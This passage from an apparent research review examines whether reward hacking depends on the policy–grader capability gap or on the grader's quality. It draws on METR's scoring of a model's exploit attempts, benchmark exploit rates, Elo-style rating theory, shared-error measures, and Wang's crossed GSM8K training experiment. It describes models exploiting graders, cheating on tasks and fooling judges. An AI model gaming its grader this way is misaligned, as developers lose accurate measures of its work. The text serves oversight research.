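| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

None of the three scoring rules shows what the model could have done honestly. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it couldn't have solved those tasks, while counting them as successes assumes that it could. Discarding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other evidence, it believes that the model's software and research abilities are not far beyond those of competing models.

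Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a time horizon of 11.3 hours as about level with Claude Opus 4.6's. If a developer trained GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader, their time horizons would be nearly equal under METR's usual rule, but the policy's would be about 24 times as long as the grader's under the most lenient rule.

The distortion can reverse a comparison between two models. In Ren and colleagues' data, GPT-5.5 gets 48.1% of answers right and Kimi K3 gets 46.9%. Without the answers that the panel flagged as shortcuts, GPT-5.5 drops to 38.0% and Kimi K3 to 41.7%, though the panel's errors could account for some of the change. In a separate experiment, the strictest instructions against shortcuts lowered three strong models' reported accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%. Their accuracy counting only properly derived answers fell less,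 from 34.7% to 31.3%, so much of the lost accuracy had not come from valid reasoning.

Exploitation barely affects scores on some benchmarks. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, found attempts at exploitation in only 38 of 2,912 trials by 14 models. Eight of those trials earned any credit, and removing that credit changed no model's rank and lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. The model that tried most often ranked in the middle of the leaderboard. The graders check the work against their own clean copy of the code, so tampering with the agent's copy gains nothing. Thaman likewise cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by securing the test environment, with almost no change in task success. How much exploitation inflates a general score therefore depends on how well the designers protected the benchmark, and two models' scores may come from benchmarks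 with very different protection.

### Is exploit skill only general ability?

One could accept all these results and still defend the scalar gap. To exploit a grader, a policy has to understand the situation, find a weakness and carry out a plan, and general ability should improve all three. On this view, the difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 is in willingness, and any sufficiently able model could exploit graders as well as o3 if training rewarded it.

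*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let five models play a word game in which they could also get the answer through an illegitimate shortcut, hidden at six levels of difficulty. The harder the shortcut was to find, the less often models took it. Two of the models took the easiest one in every run and never managed a harder one. Zhong and colleagues similarly found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. A hard task in a large software project requires a good deal of understanding, even from someone who only wants to pass the tests.

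But ability also makes exploits less necessary. Thaman made the tasks harder to solve honestly without changing the opportunities for exploitation, and a typical honest solution took 23 steps with tools instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including the two that had never exploited on the standard tasks. For a task of given difficulty, a more able policy can find better exploits but has less need for them. Which effect is stronger depends on the task and the grader, so it can't be determined from a general score.

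A policy's willingness to exploit its grader before training may not matter much. When Kenton and colleagues prompted a policy to give wrong answers, training against the judge taught it to ignore the prompt, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as an unprompted policy. Rewards could override a reluctance to exploit the grader in the same way. If they always did, only ability would determine how far a policy eventually hacks its grader.

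That conclusion would hold only if exploits were always difficult. A policy can find easy ones by trial and error without much ability, as the 4-billion-parameter policy did when it learned to name too many features. The most capable models also don't exploit the most once reinforcement learning has had its effect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate of Thaman's 13 models, and nine of the others were better at the tasks. General ability probably limits how difficult an exploit a policy can find, but weak and strong policies can both exploit a grader with an easy weakness.

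## Outcomes that depend on the pairing of policy and grader

A developer could measure exploit skill directly instead of general capability, giving each policy one score for how well it exploits graders and each grader one score for how well it resists. The difference between the two scores would predict hacking only if each policy's score held against every grader and each grader's score held against every policy. Defining the gap by a single capability score requires the same assumption, which developers can test without knowing any of the scores.

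### A check with two policies and two graders

Let p be the false acceptance rate for one pair of policy and grader. If the policy has rating r and the grader has rating s, the Elo formula amounts to

400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = r − s

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, converted into rating points, and it gives the policy's lead over the grader. A rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and a lead of 240.8 points, and a rate of 20% means a deficit of the same size. Write L(i, j) for the lead of policy i over grader j. Two policies and two graders give four leads, and

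L(1,1) − L(1,2) − L(2,1) + L(2,2) = (r₁ − s₁) − (r₁ − s₂) − (r₂ − s₁) + (r₂ − s₂) = 0

Every rating appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero whatever the ratings are. In other words, policy 1 must be the same number of points ahead of policy 2 against either grader. These invented rates break the rule:

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 80% | 20% |
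| Policy 2 | 20% | 80% |

The sum is 4 × 240.8, or about 963 points, instead of zero. The best-fitting Elo ratings are those whose predictions reproduce each player's average result, as *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proved. Here both policies and both graders average 50%, so all the ratings are equal and the formula predicts 50% for every pair. Each of the four predictions is wrong by 30 percentage points.

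Replacing the Elo formula with another one wouldn't help, as long as a larger gap always means more accepted errors. Policy 1 would need a higher score than policy 2 because it does better against grader A, but a lower score because it does worse against grader B.

Results can also fail the check in a milder way, where the policies come out in the same order with both graders. Suppose policy 1 gets 60% of its wrong answers past grader A and 80% past grader B, while policy 2 gets 50% past each. Policy 1 leads by 70 points with grader A and 241 with grader B, so the sum is off by about 170 points. The ratings could still put the policies in the right order, but the size of the gap would mean something different for each grader.

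Passing the check doesn't establish the scalar claim, because the check allows each policy and each grader its own rating, as Engels and colleagues did with their role ratings, and doesn't test whether those ratings follow from a general score. Failing it is more informative, because it rules out both role ratings and general scores. A full 15-by-15 table like theirs has 225 win rates and 29 free ratings, which leaves 196 independent checks. With 50 games per pair, the number they played in Wargames, the standard error of a single check is about 98 points when the win rates are near 50%. A failure of 170 points could easily be luck, but one of 963 points could not.

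The failure can also stay hidden when some policies and graders have never been tested against each other. Without the result for policy 2 against grader A, ratings fit the other three results in the table perfectly, with policy 2 ahead of policy 1 by 482 points. They predict that policy 2 will get 98.5% of its wrong answers past grader A, but the true figure is 20%. If the missing result is policy 2 against grader B instead, the ratings again fit perfectly, but policy 1 is 482 points ahead. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved more generally that if the true log-odds are not differences between ratings, at least two schedules of matches always lead to different final ratings for the same players. A developer who tests each new policy only against the newest grader has chosen one such schedule, probably without thinking of it as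 a choice.

### Transitive, additive and cyclic games

In rating theory, a single number per player can describe only some kinds of contest. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023), a game is transitive if, whenever player 1 is favored over player 2 and player 2 is favored over player 3, player 1 is also favored over player 3. It is additive if the log-odds of 1 beating 2 plus those of 2 beating 3 equal those of 1 beating 3. In a fully cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, the players can be ordered so that each beats the next and the last beats the first.

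Every additive game is transitive, but many transitive games are not additive, and in those games Elo ratings can put players in the wrong order. Suppose player 1 beats each of two other players 60% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 90% of the time. The correct order is 1, 2, 3. But player 1's win rates add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and player 2's to 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. Because the Elo fit matches each player's total, player 2 gets the higher rating. The Elo formula then gives player 2 a better than even chance against player 1, who wins 60% of their matches.

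In a cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors, Elo ratings carry no information. All three moves get the same rating, so the formula gives 50% for contests whose result is certain. Balduzzi and colleagues found a less artificial cycle among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that relied on a network for evaluating positions won 70% of its games against a version that relied on a network for proposing moves. The move-proposing version beat an older program, Zen, every time, yet Zen beat the position-evaluating version in 60% of games. If Elo's model held, the odds of 3 to 2 and 7 to 3 would multiply to 3.5 to 1, and Zen would win 78% of its games against the move-proposing version, but it won none. Elo ratings gave the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings.

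Cycles tend to arise when a contest draws on several skills or strategies, as *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) points out. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) state more exactly in *The Network HHD* that results become more transitive as a player's performance against one opponent more closely matches its performance against another. For graders, this suggests checking how well a policy's success against one grader predicts its success against another. In the invented table, policies that do well against grader A do badly against grader B.

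### Ratings with more than one number

Giving each player several ratings does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose each model has a score for mathematics and one for code, and the prediction weights them equally. Each model's weighted sum is a single number, so the prediction is the same as ordinary Elo. Balduzzi and colleagues note that this happens with any number of skills if the weights are fixed. The prediction can describe a cycle only if the weights change with the opponent.

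Their multidimensional Elo does this. Besides its rating r, each player i gets two numbers, a and b, and the probability that player i beats player j is

p = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ + aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function and one unit of r is worth about 174 Elo points. One can picture a and b as coordinates on a map. If two players lie in the same direction from the center, the extra term is zero and only their ratings count. For rock-paper-scissors, the three players have equal ratings and sit at equal distances around a circle. With a radius of 2, the extra term is 3.46 in favor of the winner of each pairing, which gives the right winner a 97% chance every time.

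For the three Go programs, the extended formula predicted win rates of 72%, 98% and 55%, and the actual rates were 70%, 100% and 60%. Across the eight programs that Balduzzi and colleagues rated, the typical error fell from about 11 percentage points with ordinary Elo to about 5. Part of this improvement comes from the extra flexibility, because the extension adds two numbers per program to fit only 28 pairings.

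Bertrand and colleagues proposed a simpler system with two numbers per player, which they call a disc rating. If the game is transitive, the numbers are a strength u and a consistency v, and

p = σ(vᵢvⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ))

The stronger player is always the favorite, but the players' consistencies determine by how much. If their strengths differ by 1 and both consistencies are 1, the stronger player wins 73% of the time. Raising one player's consistency to 2 increases this to 88%, and lowering it to 0.5 reduces it to 62%. The more consistent a player is, the more reliably they beat weaker opponents and lose to stronger ones.

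The disc rating fits the milder failure of the four-cell check, in which both graders agreed on the order but disagreed about the distance. A grader with noisy verdicts would have low consistency, and the same difference in strength would then affect the outcome less. A scalar gap would still have the right sign in such cases, but its size would not have a fixed meaning, so a developer could not use one pair's results at a 100-point gap to predict another's.

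### When one side only produces and the other only grades

Here, policies only submit answers and graders only grade them, so a three-way cycle, which can occur among chess players, is impossible. The smallest loop runs from policy 1 to grader A, then to policy 2, to grader B and back to policy 1. The four-cell check adds up the log-odds around that loop.

Balduzzi and colleagues worked out the theory for a table with models in the rows and tasks in the columns, which has the same structure as a table of policies and graders. If every entry equals the model's skill minus the task's difficulty, one score per model and one per task are enough to reproduce the table. Whatever remains after subtracting the averages depends on the pairing. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, splits this remainder into hidden traits of the models and matching traits of the tasks.

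With graders in place of tasks, the simplest such formula is

L = r − s + x·y

where x belongs to the policy and y to the grader. In the invented table, r and s are zero for everyone, x is 1 for policy 1 and −1 for policy 2, and y is 240.8 for grader A and −240.8 for grader B. The traits could stand for a kind of mistake. Perhaps policy 1 tends to mix up units and policy 2 tends to drop minus signs, while grader A overlooks wrong units and grader B overlooks wrong signs. All four models could have the same general score.

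### Shared mistakes as a cause

A likely reason a grader would miss one policy's errors and catch another's is error overlap, the extent to which two models make the same mistakes beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. A grader without a reference answer has to rely on its own knowledge, so it is likely to accept a policy's mistake if it would have made the same one.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), the measure of overlap is Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. The adjustment is necessary because accurate models agree often without having anything else in common. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions, but two that are 50% accurate will both be right on only 25%. The formula is

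CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each multiple-choice question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, adds these products over the options, and then averages over the questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)·m

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1), the chance that two independent wrong answers coincide. CAPA is 0 if the models agree as often as independent models would, 1 if they always agree, and negative if they agree less often than chance. An older measure, error consistency, counts any two wrong answers as agreement. CAPA counts them as agreement only to the extent that the models choose the same wrong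 option.

To see how overlapping errors affect a grader, suppose a policy answers 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. Two graders also answer 20 wrong each, and each accepts the policy's answer whenever it matches its own.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes shared with the policy | 16 | 4 |
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
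| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Agreement with the policy | 92% | 68% |
| CAPA | 0.75 | 0 |

The policy and both graders solve 80% of the questions, and both graders judge with 80% accuracy, so the scalar gap is zero in both pairs by any of these measures. Yet grader A accepts four times as many wrong answers as grader B. About 17% of the answers grader A rewards are wrong, compared with 6% for grader B. The four mistakes that the policy shares with grader B match what chance would produce, because two independent models that are each wrong on 20% of questions will both be wrong on 4%.

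Grader A's leniency depends on the policy it grades. A second policy with the same accuracy could share 4 mistakes with grader A and 16 with grader B, and then grader B would miss most of the errors. The false acceptance rates would be 80% for grader A and 20% for grader B on the first policy, and 20% and 80% on the second. These are the rates that failed the check by 963 points.

### Higher scores for similar models

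Goel and colleagues tested whether real judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. They put 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions to 39 models, each in multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Nine judges, open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, marked each free-text answer right or wrong without seeing the solution.

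Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. That figure exaggerates the effect of similarity, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, all statistically significant. Squared, they show that similarity accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in a judge's scores that accuracy leaves unexplained. These percentages may still be somewhat high, because multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of the ability to answer in free text, and similarity to a good judge may reflect some of the ability that accuracy misses.

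In one example, Qwen2.5-72B judged free-text answers and marked 71% of those from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model was less accurate, getting 41% right while the Llama model got 51%. If those accuracies carried over to free text, the judge accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers from the small model (about half) and at least 16 of every 49 from the Llama model (about a third). This calculation is rough because the formats differ. A developer who looked only at general scores would see a larger gap between the judge and the small Qwen model, and might feel safer with that pair.

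*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a simpler experiment on the HELM benchmark collection that used the judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong. Strong judges can therefore be risky too, although weaker graders are commonly considered the dangerous ones. A strong judge has more wrong answers to accept when it grades a weak model, and part of the damage when a weak judge grades a strong model is that good answers go unrewarded. The paper recommends checking each combination of model and judge separately against true answers.

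Similarity also matters when one model trains on another's labels. Goel and colleagues used small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned for a task, to label training examples for larger models of 7 to 9 billion. Across 12 pairs and 15 tasks, the larger model improved more when its mistakes differed more from its supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement). Controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35 but didn't eliminate it. The larger models learned from a fixed set of labels, not from scores on their own answers, so the experiment measures what a supervisor can teach and not how a policy hacks it.

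These experiments are all correlational. As Goel and colleagues say, proving that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that. They also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, which would not reveal whether two models share a prose style or a tendency to skip steps.

### Errors that become more alike

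Goel and colleagues then looked at how overlap changes as models improve. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty did not seem to explain this, and the trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions.

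Those models are from 2025 or earlier, but more recent work finds overlap too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers. In up to 28% of their comparisons, a test that treated the judges as independent found one system significantly better than another, but a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

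Using a different type of judge may not remove the overlap in errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, at grading against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high reasoning effort. But the two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the paper lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible reason. When a label is wrong, every good judge will appear to make the same error, so some of the measured overlap comes from errors in the labels.

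If growing overlap led every grader to share the same blind spots with every policy, the pairing would matter less, and a single number might rank the pairs quite well. But a curve fitted on older models, whose mistakes differed more, would underestimate hacking in newer pairs with the same gap. The function f in the scalar claim would then change from one generation of models to the next.

### How much pairing adds to overall strength

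When players differ greatly in strength, the stronger one usually wins, and pairing effects may be a minor correction. Research on games gives some idea of their size. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, rated programs in nine games and counted how often the ratings identified the right favorite in a pairing. The table shows six of the games.

| Game | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
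|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 93% | 96% |
| Hex (small board) | 93% | 96% |
| StarCraft II (AlphaStar programs) | 86% | 92% |
| Go (small board) | 84% | 93% |
| Kuhn poker | 81% | 91% |
| Blotto (one variant) | 71% | 99% |

Across the nine games, ordinary Elo identified the favorite in 84% of pairings on average, and the multidimensional version did so in 94%. One number per player is therefore enough to identify most favorites, which supports using a single score. But guessing would be right half the time, and these percentages are not shares of variance. They also don't measure the accuracy of the odds, which can be badly wrong even when a rating identifies the favorite in every pairing.

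Bertrand and colleagues measured errors in the odds, using invented games that mix an additive part with a cyclic one. When a quarter of the log-odds came from the cyclic part, Elo's typical error on pairings it had not seen was about 10 percentage points. The error was 19 points when half came from the cyclic part and 28 points in a purely cyclic game. In the quarter-cyclic game, two numbers per player did hardly better than one, while four cut the error to about 3 points. In random games that contained only noise, systems with more numbers per player fitted the noise and predicted worse.

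Cycles are also more common at some skill levels than others. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) built roughly 1,000 programs for each of several games, including some that tried to lose, and sorted them into layers by strength. The layers were widest in the middle, where many different styles beat and lose to one another, and narrowed towards both ends, because there are few ways to play nearly perfectly or to lose to everybody. Vadori and Savani found a similar shape in a sample of 20 AlphaStar programs, with seven in strict order at the top, a cycle of twelve below them, and one that lost to all the rest. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports that cycles among human players are most common between 1300 and 1700 Elo.

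Some evidence that a game is transitive therefore comes from the wrong skill range. Bertrand and colleagues found that chess results on the website Lichess became fully transitive once they kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, whereas StarCraft II results remained less transitive even with more than 200 games per pair. But their chess data covered only games between players rated above 2200, well above the range where cycles are most common.

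If graders behave like players in these games, the pairing will matter little for the weakest and strongest graders. A grader that accepts everything is equally easy for every policy to fool, and a formal proof checker without bugs is equally hard. Wang's arithmetic grader and the others in the training experiments are in between.

Grading may also resemble Blotto, a less typical game in which each player divides a fixed number of troops among several battlefields and the best division depends on the opponent's. Elo did worst on Blotto, and Czarnecki and colleagues found that the game's layers kept widening as players got stronger instead of narrowing. A grader with a limited budget similarly has to choose which steps of a long answer to check, and a policy does well if its errors fall in the steps that particular grader skips. If the analogy holds, better models would not make pairing effects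 disappear, but nobody seems to have measured which kind of game grading is closer to.

Small pairing effects can also matter in training, because a rating averages over many opponents but a policy often trains against only one grader. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that cycles cause more trouble for training algorithms than for human players, because an algorithm can settle on a weak strategy that happens to beat its current opponents. In their simulation, they started with a group of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled, while groups above a certain size, which differed between games, reached the strongest strategy in almost all experiments.

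With a single frozen grader, the policy trains against only that grader, so a pairing effect that is small at the start of a run could be large by the end. A check on untrained policies would miss this. The smallest experiment that could detect the change has four training runs, pairing each of two starting policies with each of two graders. Each run must be repeated enough times to separate the effect of the pairing from ordinary variation between runs.

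## Training experiments that set the gap against the grader's own quality

Crossing policies with graders also helps with the broader question of whether the course of hacking depends on the gap between the two or on the grader's own quality. Wang designed an experiment to test this, published as a preprint in October 2026, and calls the two possibilities the gap account and the judge account (here, the grader account). Under the gap account, a developer who moves to a stronger policy also needs a stronger grader, whereas under the grader account, a grader that held up against one policy should hold up about as well against the next.

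### Why one policy or one grader is not enough

Suppose that the step t at which hacking sets in follows

log t = a + b·q − c·s

where q is the grader's skill, s is the policy's skill, and a, b and c are constants. The gap account requires c = b, because only the difference q − s matters. The grader account requires c = 0.

An experiment with one policy and several graders can estimate b but not c, because s never changes. Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge and saw faster hacking, which both accounts predict. An experiment with one grader and several policies can estimate c but gives no b to compare it with. Only a crossed design, with several policies and several graders, can estimate both.

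The most informative comparison in such a design is between two policy–grader pairs with similar gaps but graders of different quality. If the gap determines hacking, hacking should develop the same way in both pairs. If the grader's own quality determines it, the weaker grader should be hacked sooner. The test is sharper if the weaker grader has the larger lead over its policy, because the two accounts then predict opposite results.

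### Measuring the grader, the gap and the hacking

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Before training, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 61%. The frozen graders came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo-2 families, had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. The experiment covered 12 policy–grader pairs in 42 training runs.

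AUC (area under the curve) measures a grader's quality. It is the probability that the grader scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A grader that gives two right answers 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.2 ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Wang measured AUC on each policy's own answers before training, so it depends on the policy as well as the grader. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen grader has an AUC of 0.844 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.808 on the larger one's.

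The capability gap in this experiment is the grader's lead over the policy:

lead = logit(AUC) − logit(policy's solving accuracy)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). For the 0.5-billion policy and the 3-billion Qwen grader, the lead is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. The scalar gap runs the other way, from grader to policy, so under the gap account a larger lead should mean slower and shallower hacking. A lead of zero doesn't mean equal skill, because the two sides take different tests.

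To measure hacking, Wang set an acceptance threshold for each cell so that the grader initially accepted 80% of right answers. With F as the false acceptance rate and F₀ as its value before training, the fooled fraction is

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

For the same cell, F rose from 26.5% to 86%, so h = 0.595 / 0.735 = 0.81. Onset, the step at which hacking sets in, depends on the threshold for h. Wang chose 0.5 in advance and added 0.3 later because the strongest grader's h leveled off just below 0.5, and several of its runs never reached that threshold. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

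The table gives all 12 cells, ordered by AUC within each policy. The leads are calculated from the published AUCs and accuracies, and the onsets are averages over two to four runs.

| Policy | Grader | AUC | Grader's lead | Onset (h = 0.3) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 1.8 | 14.0 | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 1.9 | 12.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 1.9 | 18.7 | 0.83 |
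| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 2.3 | 17.2 | 0.85 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 2.4 | 23.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 2.4 | 17.4 | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 2.7 | 49.4 | 0.37 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.3 | 17.0 | 0.97 |
| 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.697 | 0.4 | 34.4 | 0.80 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.702 | 0.4 | 18.0 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.808 | 1.0 | 22.5 | 0.65 |
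| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 1.5 | 44.8 | 0.41 |

### The two comparisons chosen in advance

Wang chose two comparisons before running the 3-billion Qwen grader, although results for the 1.5-billion and 7-billion Qwen graders were already in. The first comparison paired the 0.5-billion policy with the 3-billion grader, which led it by 2.40, and the 1.5-billion policy with the 7-billion grader, which led it by 1.49. The gap account predicts that the 3-billion grader will last at least as long as the 7-billion grader. Instead, h reached 0.5 at about step 26 with the 3-billion grader and step 90 with the 7-billion grader, a ratio of 3.5. The ratio was 2.6 for reaching 0.3, and h plateaued at 0.82 with the 3-billion grader and 0.41 with the 7-billion grader.

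In the second comparison, the 1.5-billion-parameter grader had a lead of 1.76 over the small policy, and the 3-billion-parameter grader had a lead of 0.99 over the larger policy. The grader with the larger lead again failed first, at about step 19, compared with step 37 for the other.

Both comparisons change the policy and the grader together, but the table lets us separate the two changes. With the 3-billion grader, moving from the small policy to the larger one delays onset from step 17.4 to 22.5, a factor of 1.3. Replacing that grader with the 7-billion one then delays onset to step 44.8, a factor of 2.0. Most of the delay therefore comes from the better grader. The rest comes from the more capable policy, and it also counts against the gap account because that policy took longer to fool the same grader.

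Across all 12 cells, the plateau correlates more strongly with the grader's AUC than with the lead. The table shows rank correlations with 95% intervals.

| | With the grader's AUC | With the grader's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14) | −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) |
| Onset (h = 0.3) | 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92) | 0.15 (−0.52 to 0.72) |

Grader size predicts the plateau much less well than AUC does. Three graders of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all about 15 times as large as the 0.5-billion policy they graded, had plateaus of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo-2), though a gap based on parameter count would be nearly the same for all three. But AUC doesn't fully predict the plateau either. The 8-billion Llama grader and the 3-billion Qwen grader had almost identical AUCs on the same policy, and therefore almost identical leads, but their plateaus were 0.67 and 0.82.

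Part of the difference between families may arise because their graders miss different mistakes. Wang had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model score wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen graders. Answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen grader hardly fooled the Llama model, while those that had fooled the larger Qwen graders fooled it to some extent.

### What twelve cells cannot settle

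The correlations favor the grader account, but Wang could not formally separate it from the other. The plateau's correlation with AUC minus its correlation with the lead is −0.38 (95% interval −0.95 to 0.00). For onset, the difference is 0.36 (0.00 to 0.91). These intervals are too narrow because they treat the cells as independent, although many share a policy or a grader.

The 12 cells do little to distinguish the accounts because they cover only two policies. Among cells with the same policy, the lead is logit(AUC) minus a constant, so the lead and the AUC rank the graders identically. Any evidence that distinguishes the accounts must therefore come from the difference between the two policies.

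The results for that difference are mixed. At the 0.3 level, the larger policy took longer to fool three of the four graders that both policies trained against, though not always by a clear margin. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader, Wang's preregistered primary analysis found the reverse, as the gap account predicts. Three of the larger policy's four runs reached h = 0.5, but only one of the smaller policy's four did. Wang does not accept this as a real effect, because 0.5 is so close to the grader's plateau that small differences decide whether a run reaches it. The two policies reached 0.3 about equally fast. Wang's reasoning is plausible, but Wang decided to discount the result after seeing the data.

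The popular claim concerns graders weaker than the policy, and only one cell has a grader smaller than its policy. That grader, Qwen3 0.6B, has 0.39 times the parameters of the 1.5-billion policy but solves 58.5% of the problems, almost as many as the policy's 61%. It also comes from a different model family and uses a different prompt format. The policy fooled it about as quickly and deeply as it fooled the 1.5-billion Qwen2.5 grader, which shows no sign of a gap effect, but the Qwen2.5 grader's plateau was already 0.97, so there was almost no room for a worse result. The cell also breaks the AUC pattern, because the 3-billion Llama grader had nearly the same AUC with the same policy but lasted almost twice as long. Wang's plan stated beforehand that this cell could not decide between the accounts.

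A control experiment used the same recipe but rewarded the policies for answers that matched the true labels. After 150 steps, the larger policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems had risen by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6). No grader had produced an average gain above 4 points in any cell, and most of those small gains were temporary. The larger policy's lack of improvement under the graders was therefore due to their scores. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points from true labels (interval −1.5 to 5.9), so it might not have improved much under any grader in so short a run.

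Accuracy on the training problems overstates how much the policy improved. The policy samples its answers at random during training, and early training mostly made it produce its most likely answer more consistently. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen grader, the larger policy's sampled answers to held-out problems were 23 points more accurate, but its most likely answers were only 3.5 points more accurate, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. A developer who watched only the sampled answers would have seen progress while the grader was already failing.

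Wang also looked for a better predictor than AUC. The best of eight candidates on the first eight cells was the calibration slope, which measures how sharply an answer's chance of being right rises with the grader's raw score. Ignoring sign, its correlation with the plateau was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed this choice and tested it blind on three new graders. AUC put all three in the correct order, while the slope got one of the three pairwise orderings wrong. The slope's average error in predicting the plateau was 0.19, compared with 0.095 for AUC. The test was inconclusive, though, because a random guess orders three graders correctly one time in six.

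These results all come from one task, one prompt and one training recipe, with policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters. A grader that reasons before answering, or a policy many times more capable, might behave differently. Wang also added several analyses after seeing results, including the definition of the lead in terms of skill.

The paper discloses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments, computed the statistics and drafted the manuscript. Wang directed the project, reviewed each stage and checked the figures. The plan for each stage was fixed before its runs, which limits how far either of them could adjust the questions to fit the results. Independent checking will require the code and logs, which Wang promises to release.

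### Scaling laws before and after

The best-known precedent is a set of experiments from 2022, in which Gao and colleagues also found a clearer effect from the grader's quality than from the policy's. The coefficient β in their curve shrank roughly in line with the logarithm of the size of the reward model, which served as the learned grader. The gap between the reward model's score and the true reward was almost the same for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

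Those runs tested conditions that Wang's did not. One of the reward models had only 12 million parameters, so the policies were 100 and 500 times its size. Even there, a fivefold change in relative size made little difference. Results were similar with a reward model of 3 billion parameters, which is larger than one policy and smaller than the other. The researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize faster, but it moved less far from its starting point in the same number of steps. They suggest that a larger policy may imitate human examples better without optimizing harder against the grader.

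The comparison still rests on only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues' footnote about conflicting internal findings concerns how much training data reward models need, so it doesn't weaken the policy-size result. Wang's paper mistakenly says the conflict is with that result.

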